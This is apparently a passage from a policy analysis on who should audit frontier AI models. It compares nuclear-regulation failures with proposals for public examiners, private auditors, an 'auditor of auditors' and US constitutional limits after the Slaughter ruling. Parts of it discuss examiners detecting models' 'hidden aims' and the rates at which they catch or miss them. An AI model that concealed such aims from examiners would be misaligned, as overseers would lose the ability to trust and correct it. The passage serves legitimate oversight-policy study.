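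A developer's own team has the best access to a model and can start work before it is finished. Anthropic's researchers have published unwelcome findings about their own models. But managers can ignore their staff, as Chubu's managers did for years, and a report by employees that clears their employer will not persuade many sceptics. TEPCO's internal inquiry into Fukushima had that problem even though it had a panel of outside experts.

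A developer that hires an outside auditor still decides who gets next year's work. Gujarat's audits worked this way before the reform. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying the annual auditor's fee to the audit's findings, but the auditor would still want the next contract. In accounting, an auditor's independence can be questioned if more than 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet such a limit, because there are so few leading developers.

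A pool of auditors would address how auditors are appointed and paid without a new government agency, but it would have few auditors and, if it were voluntary, developers could leave.

An industry body might get franker answers than an outsider, as INPO presumably does from plant staff. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could be the start of such a body. But American nuclear operators mostly run similar plants and gain little from each other's secrets, while AI developers compete to build the best model. Few of them would let a rival's engineers study their weights. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, so the public learns almost nothing from them, and it works alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down.

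Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which has hired people with experience at leading developers. It belongs to the government's science and technology department, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, was likewise part of a ministry that promoted the industry it regulated. But the institute is weaker than NISA because it cannot compel developers to cooperate, whereas NISA had legal authority to support its inspections.

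A regulator's clearest advantage in the nuclear record is its ability to get evidence. Chubu's fraud came out after the NRA demanded the contractor's original reports, and NAIIC used legal powers to get documents from NISA itself. But a regulator may be slow to hire, and a president or minister may control it. In a letter dated 16 September 2026 and published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It wants the government to set binding standards and make independent audits compulsory.

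Several examiners may find more than one would, and having several reduces the damage any one of them can do. If two teams each catch 60% of hidden aims and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%, but the second team adds nothing if both use the same tools and miss the same aims. Japan's double-checking had this flaw, because NISA's reviewers relied on guides that the Nuclear Safety Commission had written for its own reviews.

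More examiners also means more false alarms. If two teams each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given sound model is nearly 10%. An examiner may also work less carefully if it expects another to catch its mistakes. It is therefore better for some teams to start without seeing the others' results, and for all teams to publish their findings separately before anyone reconciles them.

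Former colleagues will work on every side of these arrangements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's earlier AI safety law, discloses that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports under that law. In a field this small, disclosure and rules about specific cases are more practical than seeking examiners with no ties.

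### Public examiners or private ones

Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or outside experts appointed by those bodies, to run the tests that need full or partial access to a model's internals. They argue that the risks are uncertain and potentially severe, that checking a developer's claims is expensive, and that the results could help criminals or hostile states. There are also few leading developers, so even a slow public body might keep up with the audits. Private firms, supervised by the government, would handle more standard work, such as reviews of management and security or tests that need only the model's answers.

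This would require hundreds of government staff in a country like the United States, by a rough estimate. The American government had about 40 people working on cybersecurity audits of nuclear plants, which the researchers scaled up to between 1,250 and 2,000 to match the size of the AI industry in 2024. The equivalent figure for medical devices was only 100 to 200. The study also assumes that an arrangement works well if the examiner suits the conditions of its industry. Reactors are an awkward example, because the NRC examined them directly and still missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

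Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, commercial and non-profit, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do everything themselves. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to police this market, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. The new body would set standards, accredit auditors, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could pay staff more than a government agency could, but the government would have to approve its standards.

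The paper acknowledges that the industry might capture this body too. It recommends that many of the board members come from outside both AI and auditing, that funding come from varied sources, and that more than one government have the power to appoint and remove members. It does not settle how to pay the auditors, but in January 2026 it called for progress by the end of the year on alternatives to payment by the companies being audited. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from a market in audits, so its preference for private firms deserves close scrutiny.

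The two proposals overlap a good deal. Brundage and colleagues list government bodies among the possible auditors, and Stein and colleagues would let private experts do sensitive work if a public body appointed them. They disagree mainly about who should normally hold access and who should choose the people who use it.

The nuclear record suggests that a public body is better placed to get the access an overseer needs. An overseer that checks an auditor's paperwork but can't examine the model is in the position of the NRA at Hamaoka, which could have confirmed only that Chubu chose the right wave from the 20 it submitted. To repeat an audit properly, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, the overseer would need the same weights, activations and training records as the original team. A legal right to demand them would be much more dependable than a contract.

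The private model has the advantage in staffing. A public body could hold the legal right of access and assign private teams to use it, paying them from compulsory fees. The developer would then lose its influence over the teams' appointment and pay, and the government would not have to hire hundreds of specialists at once. The public body would still need enough experts of its own to recognise poor work, and NISA often lacked such experts.

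Neither proposal can make up for a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend. An overseer that set detailed standards too early might force every auditor to use the same weak method.

### What an American examiner could look like after *Slaughter*

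The *Slaughter* ruling makes it hard for Congress to give an AI regulator the legal independence that the NRC had before 2026. The president can probably dismiss an agency's leaders over policy if the agency writes binding rules, decides cases or takes companies to court. Congress could still create an AI regulator with secure fees, expert staff and a right to see models' internals, but the regulator would need some other protection from the White House.

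One option is an advisory body that examines models and publishes its findings but cannot order anyone to act on them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes in a similar way and leaves other agencies to act on most of its recommendations. The Supreme Court's majority left open whether Congress can protect the leaders of bodies that only investigate and report from removal. An AI examiner would also need to compel developers to provide evidence, which a court might treat as executive power. Congress could reduce that risk by having a separate agency enforce the examiner's demands for evidence.

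This division has some merit apart from the ruling, because whether a model has a hidden aim is a factual question and how much risk to accept is a political one. An independent body could report on the model, and an official who answers to the president could decide whether to restrict it. If the official ignored a warning, the public would at least know about it.

Congress could also give the work to GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch and has already investigated the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. Congress can remove that person, however, and in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO could therefore examine models and publish its findings, but could not license or suspend a model. It would also depend on Congress for its budget, and senators have threatened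 the NRC's budget before.

States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers and does not limit how states protect their own officials. California or Illinois could give an examiner fixed terms, protection from dismissal and a right to white-box access. Many leading developers are based in California, so a state body there would have considerable reach.

The FRONTIER Act would largely close this route by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits and verification of catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. A single national standard would save developers from conflicting audits, but it would make the whole country depend on one department, whose head the president can dismiss. The coalition behind the ARI letter wants Congress to set a minimum standard and let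 states add to it.

The president also cannot dismiss private auditors, but a private body that exercises government power has less protection. Congress originally allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to dismiss the PCAOB's members only for serious faults. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the president now has more control over the commission itself. An "auditor of auditors" that needed federal approval for its standards could face the same pressure. Letting other governments appoint some of its board members might make it more credible abroad, but would be hard to reconcile with American constitutional law if the board could punish American firms.

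A purely private board could avoid this by working without federal authority. Insurers, large customers or state laws could require developers to use auditors the board accredits. But the board would have no legal right to a developer's weights, so its auditors could look inside a model only if customers and insurers made access a condition of doing business.
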